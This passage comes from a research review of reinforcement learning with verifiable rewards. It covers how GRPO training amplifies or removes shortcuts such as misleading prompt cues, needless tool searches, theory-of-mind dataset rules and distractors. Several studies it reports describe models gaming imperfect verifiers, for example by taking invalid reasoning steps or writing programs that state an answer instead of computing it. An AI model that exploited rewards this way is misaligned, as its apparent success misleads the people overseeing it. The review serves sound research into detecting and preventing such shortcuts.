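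Before reinforcement learning, the model had 1,024 attempts at each problem. It solved 10 of 16 problems that fitted the limit, 3 of 16 that were one step too long, 1 of 16 that were two steps too long, and none of the 32 longer ones. Even after about 32,800 failures on those 32 problems, the average success rate could still be as high as 1 in 11,000, at 95 per cent confidence. After GRPO training on only shorter problems, the model solved problems of this length within 16 attempts. GRPO first made single steps more reliable. Compressed steps became common later and overtook single steps after about 12,500 training iterations. They increasingly reused patterns that the model had already found.

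To compare GRPO with imitation, the researchers also trained the model by rejection fine-tuning, which teaches it to copy its rewarded attempts. The model improved faster than with GRPO at first but then stalled, and it produced many more invalid steps. An answer can contain an invalid step and still end with the right letter, and copying that answer reinforces the invalid step too. GRPO also uses the failed attempts, so under its group-based reward a feature of the answers becomes more common when it appears in a larger share of the successes than of the failures on the same problem.

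For example, if two of four attempts succeed, an invalid step might appear in one success (50 per cent) and both failures (100 per cent). GRPO would then make the step less likely, while training the model to copy the successes would make it more likely. GRPO would not remove a shortcut that appears in most of the successes and few of the failures, as happens when a leaky verifier accepts it every time.

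The verifier in this experiment checked the form of each step and the final letter but not whether the steps followed the rules, so it could reward invalid reasoning. The paper's main text says that the model saw only the string, but an appendix says that it also saw the target letter. If the model saw the target, it could have earned the reward with a single invalid jump, and the low rate of invalid steps under GRPO would be surprising. If it did not, an invalid jump would usually have ended at the wrong letter, and the low rate would be expected.

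Whether compressed steps appeared at all depended on the pretraining data. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the random chains favoured contractions. With a low preference, the model never reliably learned compressed steps. In a control, they matched the total number of contractions in a successful version but broke up the long runs of consecutive contractions, and the model behaved much like the low-preference one. Even a large number of contractions was not enough unless they also followed one another in the pretraining data.

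The researchers then tried a similar task, simplifying logic circuits, with Qwen3-4B, a much larger model pretrained on ordinary text. They again limited the length. They replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless tokens so that the model could not easily use what it already knew, and fine-tuned it only on single steps. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted the limit but rarely solved longer ones, even within 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing lengths within 16 attempts, using only valid steps.

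The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model had learned a method rather than particular strings. On all 42 circuits where they were relevant, it correctly applied two compressed steps that training had required. It also applied a related step that training had never required on 7 of 9 circuits. It never applied one simplification with a different structure, which would have helped on 11 circuits. The new steps it used were therefore only small extensions of the rewarded ones.

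### What small models leave open

Krishnamurthy and colleagues are more pessimistic about new abilities than Abdulsalam and colleagues. In one of their tests, a model had to chain several short problems, passing each answer to the next. GRPO extended the skill to longer chains if fine-tuning had included chains of two, but gave no improvement if fine-tuning had included only the separate problems. They found no new strategies in any experiment. The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions, because Abdulsalam and colleagues' models also failed to build compressed steps when pretraining had not shown single steps in sequence. In both studies, the model needed some experience of combining the parts before reinforcement learning could extend its abilities.

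All five studies link the result of reinforcement learning to behaviours the model already showed, at least occasionally, after earlier training. Their findings differ mainly on how complete those behaviours must be, but their training lengths and tasks vary too much for a direct comparison. None of the studies planted a memorised test answer or a misleading hint in pretraining. The habits they examined were default tools, solution styles and single steps, so they are better evidence about how training selects among known behaviours than about contamination.

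The clean design can also exaggerate an effect. In the puzzle games, every obstacle follows the same pattern, which may be why a model learns the switch everywhere or nowhere in a given run. A model trained on ordinary text has habits that overlap and vary in form, and learning to avoid one may do little to the others. Successful groups are also much harder to count for such a model, because someone has to specify the better action in advance and recognise it in the model's output.

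Model size is another problem, because the 150-million- and 1-billion-parameter models in *Echo Chamber* ended with different styles after identical pretraining. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues ran a preliminary test on a larger model, OLMo-3-7B, by asking it to choose tools in a version of their game written in ordinary English. After one failure, the final, instruction-tuned version switched tools 95 per cent of the time where its pretrained preference was weak and 74 per cent where it was strong. It switched more often than the version from before post-training. But it won only 60 per cent of complete games with normal rules, and nearly all its losses came from replying with an invalid action. The researchers therefore could not run reinforcement learning on it or test the count of successful groups.

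## Experiments that control whether a surface cue predicts the reward

The pretraining experiments did not cover misleading hints in the prompt. To study these, a researcher can add a cue to the training prompts and control how often it accompanies the rewarded answer. The researcher then trains two copies of the same model on the same problems, one with a cue that predicts the reward and one with a cue that does not. If the trained models respond to the cue differently, its link to the reward probably caused the difference.

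### Four cues in an image-rating task

Li and colleagues, whose numerical hint served as an example earlier, tested four cues. Their model earned a reward when its rating of a photograph was close enough to the average from human judges. Each prompt also contained one of the following cues:

- an arbitrary letter, A or B
- a statement that the picture came from a good or a bad source
- an unverified preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50
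- a neutral sentence, either written once or repeated eight times

Only the source statement and the preliminary rating describe the picture's quality.

For each cue, they used GRPO to train two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. In the correlated run, one version of the cue appeared with highly rated pictures and the other with poorly rated ones about 90 per cent of the time. In the shuffled run, they assigned the versions at random. The table shows how many points the average rating of the same picture changed when they switched from one version to the other.

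| Cue | Before training | After shuffled training | After correlated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | −0.013 | −0.004 | 0.108 |
| Source statement | 0.235 | 0.006 | 1.360 |
| Preliminary rating | 0.820 | 0.007 | 1.372 |
| Repeated sentence | −0.034 | −0.009 | 0.587 |

The source statement followed the same pattern as the preliminary rating. The starting model already relied on it, and shuffled training almost completely removed that reliance, while correlated training strengthened it. The letter and the repeated sentence had almost no effect before training, so correlated training created those shortcuts. The starting model had been instruction-tuned, so its habit of trusting a stated rating may come from that stage rather than from pretraining.

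The two runs for each cue used the same pictures in the same order. The difference between them therefore cannot come from reinforcement learning in general or from the presence of extra text in the prompt. Each condition had only one run, but the four shuffled runs differed only in their cues and serve as rough repeats. Their ratings had nearly the same correlation with the human ranking in every test, between 0.814 and 0.825. (A correlation of 1 means the same order as the human judges, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means the order is partly reversed.)

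Li and colleagues then tested the models with the cues aligned as in correlated training, reversed, or removed.

| Cue | Starting model, aligned | Starting model, reversed | Correlated model, aligned | Correlated model, reversed | Correlated model, cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.611 | 0.618 | 0.843 | 0.799 | 0.821 |
| Source statement | 0.727 | 0.407 | 0.881 | −0.027 | 0.781 |
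| Preliminary rating | 0.823 | −0.315 | 0.878 | −0.011 | 0.760 |
| Repeated sentence | 0.591 | 0.637 | 0.891 | 0.594 | 0.827 |

Every correlated model did better than its shuffled counterpart when the cues were aligned, by 0.026 to 0.069, and worse when they were reversed.

The preliminary rating is a less clear case of amplification than the first table suggests. Correlated training increased its effect on the model's ratings by two thirds, from 0.820 to 1.372 points, but reversing the preliminary rating hurt the starting model's rank correlation more (−0.315) than the trained model's (−0.011). This is probably because rank correlation depends on how far the cue moves a rating compared with how far the pictures themselves move it. For example, if the starting model's ratings of good and bad pictures differ by 0.5 points, a misleading shift of 0.8 reverses their order. If training widens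 the difference to 1.4 points, a shift of 1.4 only cancels it. The trained model relied on the preliminary rating more in points, but may have relied on it less relative to the pictures. The source statement's effect grew by both measures.

The models trained with correlated cues also learned to judge the images better. With no cue in the prompt, the correlation rose from 0.613 for the starting model to 0.760 for the model trained with informative preliminary ratings. But the corresponding model trained with shuffled ratings reached 0.820, so the informative ratings seem to have displaced some of what the model could have learned from the images. The source statement caused a similar loss, but the letter and the repeated sentence caused none, perhaps because the model relied on them less.

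The experiment did not test ordinary training, in which no prompt contains a hint. Training on shuffled, uninformative hints removed the shortcut almost completely, but it gave the model thousands of chances to learn that following the hint does not increase reward. Ordinary training gives no such chances, so we cannot infer that RLVR on clean prompts would also remove the shortcut.

Real datasets may contain cues of their own. Li and colleagues found that RLVR models rated pictures from their training dataset much more accurately than the starting model did, even after the researchers averaged hundreds of the starting model's ratings for each picture. On other datasets, this advantage was small or absent. A shortcut specific to the training dataset could explain this pattern, but so could learning to recognise the dataset's types of distortion.

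### A cue that triggers a needless search

In the image task, following an informative cue increased the reward. In the search experiment by Yang and colleagues, described earlier, the cue changed a decision that the verifier never checked. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual, and half were mathematics problems for which the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could run Python code. In each run, the researchers added a cue to every question of one type, then tested whether it triggered that type's tool on questions of the other type.

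Three of the cues were related to searching: the web-index tag described earlier, a tag reading "REFERENCE", and an instruction, common in systems that retrieve documents, to put the final answer between particular tags. The table shows how many percentage points each cue added to the share of mathematics problems on which the model searched. The harder problems came from the DeepMath collection, which also supplied the training problems.

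| Cue | School problems, trained without the cue | School problems, trained with it | Harder problems, trained without the cue | Harder problems, trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | +1.4 | +39.2 | −0.3 | +19.9 |
| "REFERENCE" tag | +1.4 | +20.1 | +1.0 | +7.7 |
| Answer instruction | +1.8 | +9.5 | +1.5 | +21.7 |

Like the web-index shortcut, the other two were new, since the starting model searched on at most 0.4 per cent of the mathematics problems with or without a cue. The runs without a cue show that training a model to search does not necessarily make it respond to these tags. Each condition had only one run, so we can't tell how much the results vary by chance.

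The answer instruction also coincided with lower accuracy. After training with it, the model solved 93.4 per cent of school problems without the instruction and 81.6 per cent with it. Before training, the instruction had lowered accuracy by only one point. Needless searches probably explain part of the 12-point drop, but the model searched on only 9.5 per cent of the problems when given the instruction. That is too few to explain the whole drop, unless sampling error enlarged it.

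#### Why the shortcut appeared for only one tool

Yang and colleagues ran the same test in the other direction. They added code-related cues, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, to all the mathematics problems and tested whether these cues made the model run Python on factual questions. The cues had little more effect on this model than on one trained without them.

The researchers propose that this difference arises because the model associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent, while accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed between about 45 and 50 per cent. To test whether the code cues were simply weaker, they swapped the cues. Code cues on the factual questions increased searching on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 points, and search cues on the mathematics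 problems barely changed the use of Python.

The swap suggests that the strong shortcuts needed both a cue that already suggested the tool and a tool whose use was earning more reward. The model must have learned to associate "web index" with searching in earlier training, even though it did not act on that association until reinforcement learning. The image experiment partly fits this pattern. A source statement had a far larger effect than an arbitrary letter, but a repeated sentence unrelated to quality still moved ratings by more than half a point.

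The claim about competence rests on only two tools, which differed both in subject and in how well the model learned to use them. The two-strategy calculation offers another explanation. Searching raised the success rate on factual questions, so training made searches more frequent while the cue was present. If running Python did not raise the success rate on the mathematics problems, there was no reason for training to make it more frequent, with or without a cue. To separate competence from the gain in success rate, a researcher could train a model to several levels of skill with the same tool and attach the cue at each level.

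#### How strong the link has to be

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the answer instruction predicted a factual question. At 100 per cent, the instruction appeared only on factual questions, while at 50 per cent, half of the questions with the instruction were mathematics problems.

| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Extra searches, harder problems (points) | Extra searches, school problems (points) |
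|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect largely disappears as the cue's accuracy falls from 80 to 70 per cent. Such a sharp threshold is surprising, because a needless search often carries no penalty and a cue that is right 70 per cent of the time is still informative. The model may be able to recognise a mathematics problem from its text, so that a modest number of counterexamples is enough for it to stop relying on the cue. But the result comes from one cue, with one run at each level, and the web-index tag had an effect four times as large on school problems. The threshold could easily be lower for a tag like that, or for a longer training run.

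### Training problems that contain their own shortcut

The cues so far were additions to the prompt. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied shortcuts that dataset writers had created by accident in questions about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. A typical question describes someone moving an object while another person is out of the room, then asks where the absent person thinks the object is.

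They first looked for simple rules that could answer such questions without considering anyone's beliefs. They gave a language model a sample of questions with answers and asked it to propose rules, then wrote each rule as a short program and tested the program on other questions. A dataset failed if a rule beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points, or if surface features such as the length of an answer option too strongly predicted which option was correct. Four of eight popular datasets failed.

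Two simple rules answer 87 per cent of the questions in ExploreToM correctly. If a question asks about a room and the story mentions only one, that room is nearly always the answer. This rule applies to 58 per cent of the questions and gets 98 per cent of those right. The remaining questions ask about containers, and naming the container mentioned last is right 72 per cent of the time.

The researchers then trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on the answers, RLVR with written reasoning, and RLVR with the answer alone. They tested the trained models on ExploreToM and on Hi-ToM, another theory-of-mind dataset. The figures are averages of three runs.

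| Model and training | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 49.5% | 38.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.4% | 32.5% |
| RLVR with reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% |
| RLVR without reasoning | 95.8% | 32.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| RLVR with reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| RLVR without reasoning | 96.1% | 34.0% |

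Every method raised accuracy on ExploreToM above 93 per cent and lowered it on Hi-ToM by 6 to 10 points. The verifier was accurate, unlike the leaky ones described earlier, and the rules usually gave correct answers. The starting models scored far below the 87 per cent that a model could score by following the rules, so the two-strategy calculation predicts that training would favour the rules. Zhong and colleagues also had a language model grade the written reasoning, and it gave the trained models lower scores than the starting models.

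Supervised fine-tuning produced the same pattern, so the problem is not specific to reinforcement learning. The evidence that the rules caused the loss on Hi-ToM is weaker, because the researchers did not retrain the models on a version of ExploreToM where the shortcuts no longer work, for example one that mentions several rooms in each story. They cite better transfer after training on other datasets that had passed the audit, but those datasets differ from ExploreToM in many other ways.

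It is also unclear whether the shortcut was new, because the researchers did not count how often the starting models followed the rules, and a model that scores 62 per cent may be using them some of the time. A different shortcut gets 95 per cent of Hi-ToM's questions right, so the trained models' low scores there suggest that they used neither that shortcut nor sound reasoning.

#### Rewriting the stories

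The researchers then trained models on OpenToM and ToMATO, two datasets that had passed the audit, and tested the models on altered stories. They used GPT-5 to change as little of each story as possible while reversing the correct answer, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". A model that relies on the unchanged wording should repeat its old answer, which is now wrong.

| Dataset and training | Original stories | Altered stories | Change (points) |
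|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, before training | 45.0% | 46.0% | +1.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1% | 66.0% | −17.1 |
| RLVR with reasoning | 89.1% | 81.2% | −7.9 |
| ToMATO, before training | 69.0% | 68.0% | −1.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.9% | 73.8% | −14.1 |
| RLVR with reasoning | 90.0% | 85.3% | −4.7 |

The RLVR models lost about half as many points as the fine-tuned ones on OpenToM and a third as many on ToMATO. To compare models with different starting accuracies, Zhong and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the share of correctly answered original stories whose altered versions the model also answered correctly. If a model scores A on the originals and B on the altered stories, this bound is (A + B − 1)/A. For OpenToM, it is 79 per cent after RLVR and 59 per cent after fine-tuning.

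Both kinds of training left the models more sensitive to the rewriting than they had been before. The starting models did not necessarily reason more soundly, since a model that guesses is no less accurate when the correct answer changes. The remaining drop of 5 to 8 points after RLVR may reflect some dependence on surface wording, but the researchers attribute most of the remaining errors to rewrites that left the correct answer ambiguous.

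The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of written reasoning. The fine-tuned models were trained only on answer labels and answered directly, while the RLVR models reasoned first. On the original OpenToM stories, RLVR without reasoning scored 78.7 per cent, below the 83.1 per cent from fine-tuning, which suggests that the reasoning mattered a great deal. The rewriting test did not include RLVR without reasoning. Zhong and colleagues also did not fine-tune a model on worked examples of reasoning, because such examples are expensive to collect. RLVR with reasoning was more robust than direct answering in these tests, but either the reinforcement learning or the reasoning could be responsible.

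### Breaking the link in the training data

The shuffled runs in the image experiment suggest countering the shortcut by keeping the cue in the training prompts but making it uninformative. The link between cue and reward may not need to be broken completely, since the needless-searching shortcut almost vanished when 30 per cent of the cued questions were counterexamples. Controlling the cue was easier in both experiments because the researchers knew what it was and could change it without changing the problem.

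The remedy also works only if some rollouts already ignore the hint. The image model followed the preliminary rating by only 0.82 of a possible 3 points, so it had plenty of such rollouts. A model that always copied the hint would have none, much like the puzzle models that almost never tried the second tool.

The wording of a prompt can act as a cue. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) describes models that improve on prompts in the training format but get worse on rephrased versions of the same questions. This extends the earlier finding that rewarding one answer format can make a model ignore requests for another. The obvious fix is to train on many prompt templates, and the paper's method adds a penalty for inconsistent behaviour across equivalent prompts. With this method, performance fell much less after rephrasing than with ordinary GRPO, and slightly less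 on average than with GRPO trained on several templates. The paper's tests do not establish that each of its additions was needed beyond the varied templates.

*MIRA* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that accept images and text by adding misleading context to training problems that the model finds easy. The context makes some attempts fail, so GRPO can learn from these problems. Accuracy on the altered problems fell sharply at first but eventually came close to accuracy on the normal ones. The model also did better on the normal problems than one trained with ordinary GRPO. The extra difficulty, rather than any reduced reliance on the context, may explain part of that improvement.

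Adding such data does not always help. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested contrastive examples, which gave the model a reward of 1 for choosing the correct context from alternatives. Mixing these examples into ordinary training, or fine-tuning on them beforehand, either gave no useful signal or made performance collapse, although a special training objective had improved results with the same examples. Unlike the shuffled image prompts, the contrastive examples were a separate task. A model can learn to pick the right context when asked to and still be misled by the wrong one while solving something else.

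Training on clean problems can also correct bad habits deliberately introduced in earlier training. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned models on school mathematics solutions with errors in their reasoning, using 361 different mixtures, and then applied GRPO with correct problems and answers. Accuracy fell as the share of corrupted examples rose, but GRPO restored it to nearly the level of models that had seen only correct solutions, even when every example had been corrupted. The errors came from fine-tuning, so the result does not show whether habits learned from far more text in pretraining are equally easy to reverse.

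#### Irrelevant text in the prompt

Experiments with distractors, text that has no bearing on the question, are a harder test of the remedy. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to 11 existing benchmarks of document search, reasoning, tool use, and undesirable behaviour such as bias. Some distractors were random documents or unrelated chat histories. Others, called hard negatives, resembled the question but offered nothing useful. The researchers filtered the hard negatives to remove any that changed the right answer or gave it away.

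All seven models that Lee and colleagues tested did worse with distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents and to 48.0 with hard negatives. The largest reported drop was 80.6 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but they used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. Much of the drop comes from one customer-service test, where the score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average of the same 11 scores, the drop is about 45 per cent, which is still large.

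These models were vulnerable before the researchers trained them, but the study cannot show at which stage the weakness arose. DeepSeek-R1, another of the seven, had already gone through extensive RLVR, and its average still fell by 34 per cent with hard negatives. Training on clean prompts evidently does not ensure that a model can ignore irrelevant text.

Lee and colleagues then trained three models on a new set that included random and misleading distractors. Since the distractors carried no useful information, the setup resembles the shuffled arm of the image experiment. Supervised fine-tuning usually made the models worse. GRPO with a reward for the final answer improved the average score in eight of nine combinations of model and distractor type, though often by little. The image model, by contrast, almost entirely stopped following its hints.

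A difference between the tasks may explain this. The image cue took one of two fixed forms and had no other use, so the model could learn to ignore it in every prompt. The distractor text changed each time, and the training set also contained useful hints, so the model could not rely on one rule for what to ignore and had to judge which parts of each prompt were relevant.

### Rewarding decisions as well as answers

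To penalize needless searches, Yang and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge each tool call. It was given the question, the tool's name and the input, and decided whether a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. Each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5 points, compared with the 1 point earned for a correct answer.

With this penalty, the model searched on at most 0.3 per cent of mathematics problems for all three search cues, whether or not the cue was present. Accuracy on mathematics problems stayed about the same or rose. For example, after training with the web-index tag, accuracy on tagged school problems was 83.0 per cent without the penalty and 92.8 per cent with it. The penalty worked without any change to the training data, in which the cue remained perfectly linked to factual questions.

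However, a penalty on tool calls could also discourage useful searches. The published results for this reward cover only mathematics problems, so they do not show whether the model still searched on factual questions that needed a search. If the judge made systematic mistakes, training could also give the model a new shortcut, as it can with a leaky verifier.

Lee and colleagues asked the model to copy or paraphrase the helpful information from the prompt into a marked passage of its reasoning. A judge compared the passage with a stored reference, and a match earned a reward on top of the one for the final answer. The table shows average scores when the prompt contained hard negatives.

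| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and evidence rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Training used the same data with both rewards, so the data cannot explain the difference between the last two columns. The evidence reward did better in all nine combinations of model and distractor type, but usually by only a few points. For the two smaller models in the table, most of the improvement came from the answer reward. Lee and colleagues conclude that an answer reward alone fails to make models robust, a conclusion that fits the larger model better than the smaller two.

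Their most impressive figure seems to be a mistake. They report that the evidence reward raised Qwen3-4B's average with random documents from 35.7 to 55.5, compared with 38.1 for the answer reward, but the 11 individual scores they list for the evidence reward have a harmonic mean of about 44.7. Most of the remaining advantage over the answer reward comes from a single logical reasoning test.

They give two reasons why an answer reward is less effective. A model that lacks the necessary knowledge and a model confused by a distractor both answer incorrectly, so the reward is the same for both. A model that ignores the useful information and answers correctly from memory still gets full reward.

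The two-strategy calculation shows how the extra reward could help. Suppose attempts that focus on the relevant text succeed 50 per cent of the time and attempts that follow a distractor succeed 40 per cent of the time. The answer reward alone then favours focusing by only 0.1. If focused attempts also earn the evidence reward 80 per cent of the time and distracted ones 10 per cent, the average total rewards are 1.3 and 0.5. The difference is now 0.8, eight times as large, so training should move towards focusing much faster. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an extra reward matters most when a shortcut often leads to the right answer.

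The main results compare each model before and after training only on prompts with distractors, so the scores alone do not show that the models became less distractible. If a model's accuracy rose equally on clean prompts, distractors would still lower it by as much as before, and the higher scores would hide this. The models' reasoning provides better evidence. During training with the evidence reward, the share of rollouts in which a distractor misled the reasoning fell steadily, and final accuracy was higher than with the answer reward alone.

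Other methods reward stability directly and need no judge to read the reasoning. *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) changes features of the prompt that don't affect the problem or its answer, then measures how much the probability of each token in a fixed response changes. A large change suggests that the model's choice of that token depends on an irrelevant feature. The paper's version of GRPO uses this measurement to vary each token's credit early in training, before switching to standard GRPO. As with shuffled cues, the researcher still has to know which features are irrelevant.

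Li and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings in the image task depend on its reasoning by replacing what it had written about one picture with what it had written about another. The 7-billion-parameter starting model mostly followed the replacement, and the correlation between its ratings and the human ranking of the actual pictures fell from 0.601 to 0.053. After training with a reward for accurate scores, the same swap lowered the correlation only from 0.893 to 0.809. A trained 32-billion-parameter model depended more on its reasoning, and its correlation fell from 0.819 to 0.393. For the smaller model, rewarding well-grounded reasoning could therefore improve the text it writes without removing the shortcut behind its ratings.

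## Altered problems and internal measurements

The researchers in the cue experiments knew which surface feature to vary, but someone inspecting an ordinary RLVR model usually does not, because a shortcut could depend on the wording, the numbers, the layout or something nobody has thought to check. One option is to give the model altered versions of familiar problems before and after training, as Zhong and colleagues did with their rewritten stories. Another is to look for changes inside the network.

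### Word problems with extra steps

In *From Reasoning to Code*, Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an instruction-tuned coding model, to solve GSM8K problems by writing programs in Prolog, a logic programming language that is rare in pretraining data. They used GRPO, running each program in an interpreter and rewarding the model for correct output and for putting the code inside the required tags.

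They then tested the model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates new versions of GSM8K problems with different numbers and details. Its two harder sets also add clauses to each problem, one in P1 and two in P2. The table shows the share of problems the model solved at least once in four attempts, with one example program in the prompt.

| Test | Before training | After standard GRPO | With a length reward | With a length reward and no KL penalty |
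|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.4% | 67.2% | 85.6% | 89.3% |
| P1 (one extra clause) | 75.4% | 47.0% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| P2 (two extra clauses) | 58.8% | 20.1% | 67.9% | 71.7% |

Standard GRPO lowered the model's scores on all three tests and affected P2 the most. The P2 score fell from 72 per cent of the GSM8K score before training to 30 per cent afterwards. The share of GSM8K problems that the model solved on all four attempts also fell, so greater similarity among the attempts does not fully explain the lower scores.

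This does not prove that the model had learned a shortcut. P2 problems are longer as well as different, and any weakened model would lose more on them because each extra clause adds a chance of error. The model's outputs are stronger evidence. Its answers became shorter during training, and Pennino and colleagues describe a collapse into short, memorised patterns. Some programs, mostly from smaller models, stated a value instead of calculating it. The interpreter checks only the output, so such a program earns the full reward for correctness whenever the value is right.

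Two changes to the training recipe reversed the damage. One added a reward, as large as the reward for a correct answer, for reasoning of about 90 to 130 tokens. The other removed the KL penalty, which is normally used to discourage moving away from the starting model. Pennino and colleagues think this penalty caused the collapse by holding the model too close to its old habits. That doesn't easily explain why the trained model scored far below its starting point. The length reward also raised all three scores above their starting points with the penalty still in place. With both changes, the P2 score was 80 per cent of the GSM8K score, a slightly higher ratio than before training. GRPO on the same problems could therefore make the model either more or less robust, depending on the rest of the recipe.

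### The same board in different forms

Results on altered problems are easier to interpret if the alteration leaves the difficulty unchanged. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, studied tic-tac-toe, which has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a program can work out the best move in each. They used GRPO to train three small instruction-tuned models, with equal rewards for a legal move, the required format and the best move.

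The models received positions described in words or as a board drawn with text characters, and in some tests random symbols replaced X and O. The table shows how often each model chose the best move. The trained models had learned first to play legal moves and then to play the best ones. The untrained models were not tested with the new symbols.

| Model | Described in words | In words, new symbols | Drawn board | Drawn board, new symbols |
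|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, untrained | 8.0% | – | 12.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained | 75.6% | 70.1% | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, untrained | 0.4% | – | 1.7% | – |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, trained | 42.1% | 37.7% | 37.3% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, untrained | 8.0% | – | 7.7% | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained | 27.3% | 26.2% | 22.6% | 22.2% |

When the board was described in words, new symbols lowered the trained models' accuracy by 1 to 6 points. Drawing the board instead lowered the best model's accuracy by 25 points and that of the other two by about 5. The best model had therefore come to depend on the layout. Layout had made little difference to it before training, but its accuracy then was only 8 per cent on one layout and 12 per cent on the other, so it had little to lose. Training still raised its accuracy by 38 points on drawn boards, more than half of the 68-point gain on described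 ones.

Nagar and Tan forced the untrained models to answer in the required template, to check that the gains did not come only from learning the format. They scored 0.4 to 8 per cent on described boards with the template, and 27 to 76 per cent after training. But the template did not help the models with the move code, which numbers X's squares from 1 to 9 and O's from 10 to 18. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model named a legal move in only 11.7 per cent of positions.

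This makes the improvement in play look larger than it was. A player who chose legal moves at random would find a best move 39.2 per cent of the time in positions with at least five legal moves, and 76.0 per cent in those with one or two. The best trained model scored 63.6 and 83.1 per cent respectively. It had learned to choose well, but much of its rise from 8 per cent came from learning to name a legal move. The trained Llama model scored 27.3 per cent, which is lower than random legal play would score even in positions with at least five legal moves.

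Full games show the same thing. The untrained Qwen model forfeited 121 of 160 games by making an illegal or unreadable move. The trained one forfeited none of 154, and in the games it completed, 77 per cent of its moves were optimal.

The model scored 77.1 per cent on positions it had not seen in training and 78.7 per cent on those it had, so it had not simply memorised the training positions. When two boards were rotations or reflections of each other and each had a single best move, the model chose matching moves about 60 per cent of the time, whether or not training had included that family of positions. It had therefore not fully learned that such boards are the same position. Without the same test on the untrained model, we cannot tell whether training changed this.

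### What a measurement inside the network can establish

Behavioural tests show that a model depends on a feature of the prompt, but not how it uses that feature. To study this, researchers examine activations, the lists of numbers that a network's layers pass forward at each position in the text. The last layer's activations determine the next token. The studies discussed here use four main methods.

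| Method | What the researcher does | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a simple classifier to read a property from the activations | The information is present, though the model may not use it |
| Patching | Copies activations from one run of a model into another | The copied activations carry whatever changed the answer |
| Weight reset | Returns some layers to their weights from before reinforcement learning | The changes to those layers contributed to the trained behaviour |
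| Steering or ablation | Adds or removes a particular pattern of activation | The pattern can affect the answer, though training may have worked in another way |

Nagar and Tan trained probes on their models before, during and after GRPO, and scored each probe by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before GRPO, the probes could perfectly identify whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed (AUC 1.000). They could only partly identify the strategic situation, such as a forced block or a guaranteed win, with an AUC of 0.686 before GRPO and 0.684 afterwards. The AUC for the strategic situation stayed flat in all three models.

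They conclude that training makes the models rely more on facts stated in the prompt but does not lead them to develop strategic ideas. The probes support the second claim better than the first. The main evidence for the first is a two-dimensional map of the activations, on which the stage of the game became much more prominent during training. But a simpler measure, the share of the largest direction of variation explained by the stage of the game, stayed near 0.20.

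Their patching test also weakens the first half. They took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and copied the trained model's activations for the first board into its run on the second. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model play the first board's best move in 66 cases, up from 10 without the patch. Patches at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The move therefore seems to be determined close to the output, after the middle layers that training had reorganised. Activations that late in the network may contain little more than the chosen move.

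The strategic probe's flat results are hard to reconcile with the better play. One explanation is that the probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they would miss anything it worked out while writing. Another is that the model learned to make better use of information it already had, which the probes would not detect because they measure only whether information is present.

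### Which features grow during training

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for changes without choosing the concepts in advance. They trained a single sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into a few active features out of thousands, on activations from the starting model and all 12 later saved versions. Separate autoencoders would have produced different sets of features, while a shared one let them follow the same feature through 600 steps of GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

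Only about ten features changed substantially. The ones that grew were most active on arithmetic signs, math delimiters and the breaks between steps. The ones that shrank responded to connecting phrases and to the people, objects and units in a problem. About 86 per cent of the growth happened in the first 50 training steps.

To test whether these features mattered, Du and colleagues took the ones that had grown and added them to the starting model's activations as it generated text. They measured strict accuracy, which here required the rewarded tags or a box, and lenient accuracy, which did not.

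| Model | Answers in the required format | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.2% | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| Before training, with features added | 60.0% | 19.2% | 33.3% |
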